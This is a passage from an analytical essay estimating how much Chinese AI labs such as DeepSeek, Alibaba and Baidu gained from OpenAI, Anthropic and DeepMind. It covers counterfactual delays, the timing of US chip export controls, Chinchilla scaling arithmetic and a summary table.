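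ChatGPT made Google more secretive. In early 2023 Google reportedly told its AI researchers to hold back papers until the company had turned the work into products. Chinese labs had relied on Google's papers for the transformer, BERT, mixture of experts and ways of shrinking the attention cache. If Google had kept publishing freely, the labs might have learned some of its later methods instead of working them out themselves. Nobody outside Google knows what it held back, so it is impossible to say how much they lost. DeepSeek may have invented some of its methods partly because it could no longer read about Google's.

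Chip controls could have had a larger effect. KrASIA's *ChatGPT rush kicks US-China AI race into higher gear* dates the main American restrictions to 7 October 2022. ChatGPT came out 54 days later, so it can't have prompted them.

GPT-3 may have helped prompt the US export controls on AI chips. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that worries about AGI partly drove the Biden administration's policy, and that GPT-3's release was among the events that had drawn policymakers' attention by 2021. Washington had other reasons for the controls, including China's military and supercomputers, and had been restricting Huawei since before GPT-3. Without OpenAI, the rules would probably still have come, but perhaps somewhat later or with less emphasis on AI. In that case, more Chinese labs would have kept buying Nvidia's chips for longer. Anthropic has since lobbied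 for tighter controls, and that lobbying would have been absent if Google and Meta had led the frontier.

The timing of the export controls would also have made a late demonstration more damaging for China. High-Flyer began investing in its 10,000 A100s in 2021. If Liang had learned the lesson of GPT-3 from PaLM, in April 2022, he would have had less than five months before the United States restricted sales of that chip. He could still have bought weakened versions until the rules tightened in October 2023, but start-ups founded in 2024 instead of 2023 would have been too late to buy even those. A year's delay could therefore have left Chinese firms with permanently fewer chips, unless the controls had also come a year later.

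These effects point in opposite directions, and the role of the export controls is the hardest to judge. OpenAI helped Chinese firms by alerting them while the best chips were still on sale, if the controls would have come at the same time without it. But if OpenAI's progress brought the controls forward, Chinese firms lost the chance to buy some of those chips. The evidence that OpenAI helped is better, because High-Flyer's purchases are documented, while GPT-3's influence on officials is mostly inferred from timing.

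### What changes if DeepMind goes too

The first proof of scale depended little on DeepMind. Gopher was ready in December 2020, but DeepMind told nobody outside the company until a year later, after Google had announced LaMDA. Without DeepMind, Google's own groups would still have supplied the proof between May 2021 and April 2022. The main loss would have been a second large model confirming the result.

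Chinchilla would have been a bigger loss. In March 2022 DeepMind reported that developers had been making their models too large and training them on too little text. For a given amount of compute, its rule of thumb is about 20 training tokens for each parameter. Putting D = 20 × N into the usual formula gives:

C ≈ 6 × N × 20 × N = 120 × N²

With GPT-3's compute of 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP, N comes to about 51 billion parameters and D to about one trillion tokens. GPT-3 had more than three times as many parameters and less than a third as much text. Inspur's Yuan 1.0 was even further from this balance, with 245 billion parameters and about 180 billion tokens, or less than one token per parameter. Ding and Xiao write that the race for ever larger models eased after Chinchilla. DeepSeek's 67-billion-parameter model came out after that shift, in January 2024, and was trained on about 30 tokens per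 parameter.

Somebody else would have noticed that developers were making models too large for their training data. The mistake would also have been smaller without OpenAI, whose scaling paper had pointed developers towards larger models. Baidu's researchers had studied the effect of more data in 2017. A year's delay in learning to balance model size and data would have wasted a lot of compute at both American and Chinese labs, and the Chinese labs had less compute to begin with.

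Without DeepMind, the biggest difference would have been in what labs aimed for. There would have been no AlphaGo, which may have been one reason for China's 2017 AI plan and the state labs that followed. The government had already included AI in its plans in 2015, so it would probably have funded such labs anyway, though perhaps later or on a smaller scale. AGI would also have lacked its two best-funded advocates. Google's other researchers mostly worked on particular problems, and Zuckerberg did not announce AGI as Meta's aim until January 2024. Liang has been interested in AI since his student years, so DeepSeek might have pursued AGI anyway. BAAI seems less likely to have advertised "universal intelligence" in 2021 if no large Western lab had been pursuing something similar.

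The stricter baseline is guesswork after the 2023 merger, but Google would probably have been slower without DeepMind's staff and their experience of reinforcement learning, the skill reasoning models need most. Google's first reasoning model would then likely have come in 2026 instead of mid-to-late 2025, which makes it more probable that DeepSeek would have built one first.

### The cases compared

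The delays below are rough judgements that combine the dates above with the evidence on each company.

| Case | What it took from OpenAI or Anthropic | Delay if both are removed | If DeepMind goes too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu's first ERNIE models, 2019 | Little, and only through BERT | None to a few months | No change |
| Wu Dao 2.0's largest model, 2021 | A rival to beat and a fear of exclusion | A few months | Possibly longer, if BAAI itself came later |
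| PanGu-α, Yuan 1.0 and ERNIE 3.0 Titan, 2021 | Proof of scale, and for the first two the GPT design | About a year | One to two years |
| Start-ups founded in 2023 | Proof of demand | A year to 18 months | Somewhat longer |
| Alibaba's Qwen, from 2023 | Proof of demand, and some GPT-4 outputs | Several months | Somewhat longer |
| High-Flyer's chips, 2021 | The lesson that progress needs compute | One to two years, with fewer A100s | Similar |
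| DeepSeek's V2 and V3 designs, 2024 | Very little beyond that lesson | Depends on the chips | Similar |
| DeepSeek's R1, January 2025 | Proof that reasoning can be trained | A few months to a year | Similar, since DeepSeek might have been first |
| Coding agents from Moonshot and MiniMax, 2025–26 | Claude's outputs, if the accusations are right | A few months | Longer, with a weaker Gemini |

The delays can't be added together. If GPT-3's lesson had reached China a year late, the start-ups, the chatbots and the reasoning models might all have come about a year late, but the delay would not have grown by another year at each step. Later demonstrations would also have come closer together if Google had been hurrying to sell what it had learned.

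Anthropic appears only once in the table, and late. It published its first reasoning model after DeepSeek and Alibaba had shown theirs, and most Chinese firms had started before Claude was widely used. Chinese firms mainly learned from Anthropic how to build coding agents, against its wishes, and they would have learned much of this from Google or OpenAI within months. Removing OpenAI causes nearly all the longer delays.

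Alibaba's delay is shorter than the start-ups' because it needed less persuading. It had trained PLUG in 2021, it owned a cloud business that needed work for its chips, and it could adapt Llama's published design for the first Qwen models. A start-up needed investors to fund a product that did not yet exist, and in early 2023 ChatGPT was the example they understood.

The 2021 models relied on OpenAI most directly but mattered least afterwards. Few people used PanGu-α or Yuan 1.0, and neither led to one of today's leading models. High-Flyer's chips matter more because they gave DeepSeek a cluster that few companies in China could match in 2023. DeepSeek's later work grew out of a team that already knew how to run one. If Liang had waited for Google to make the same point, he might have had the same ambition and engineers but a smaller, slower cluster.
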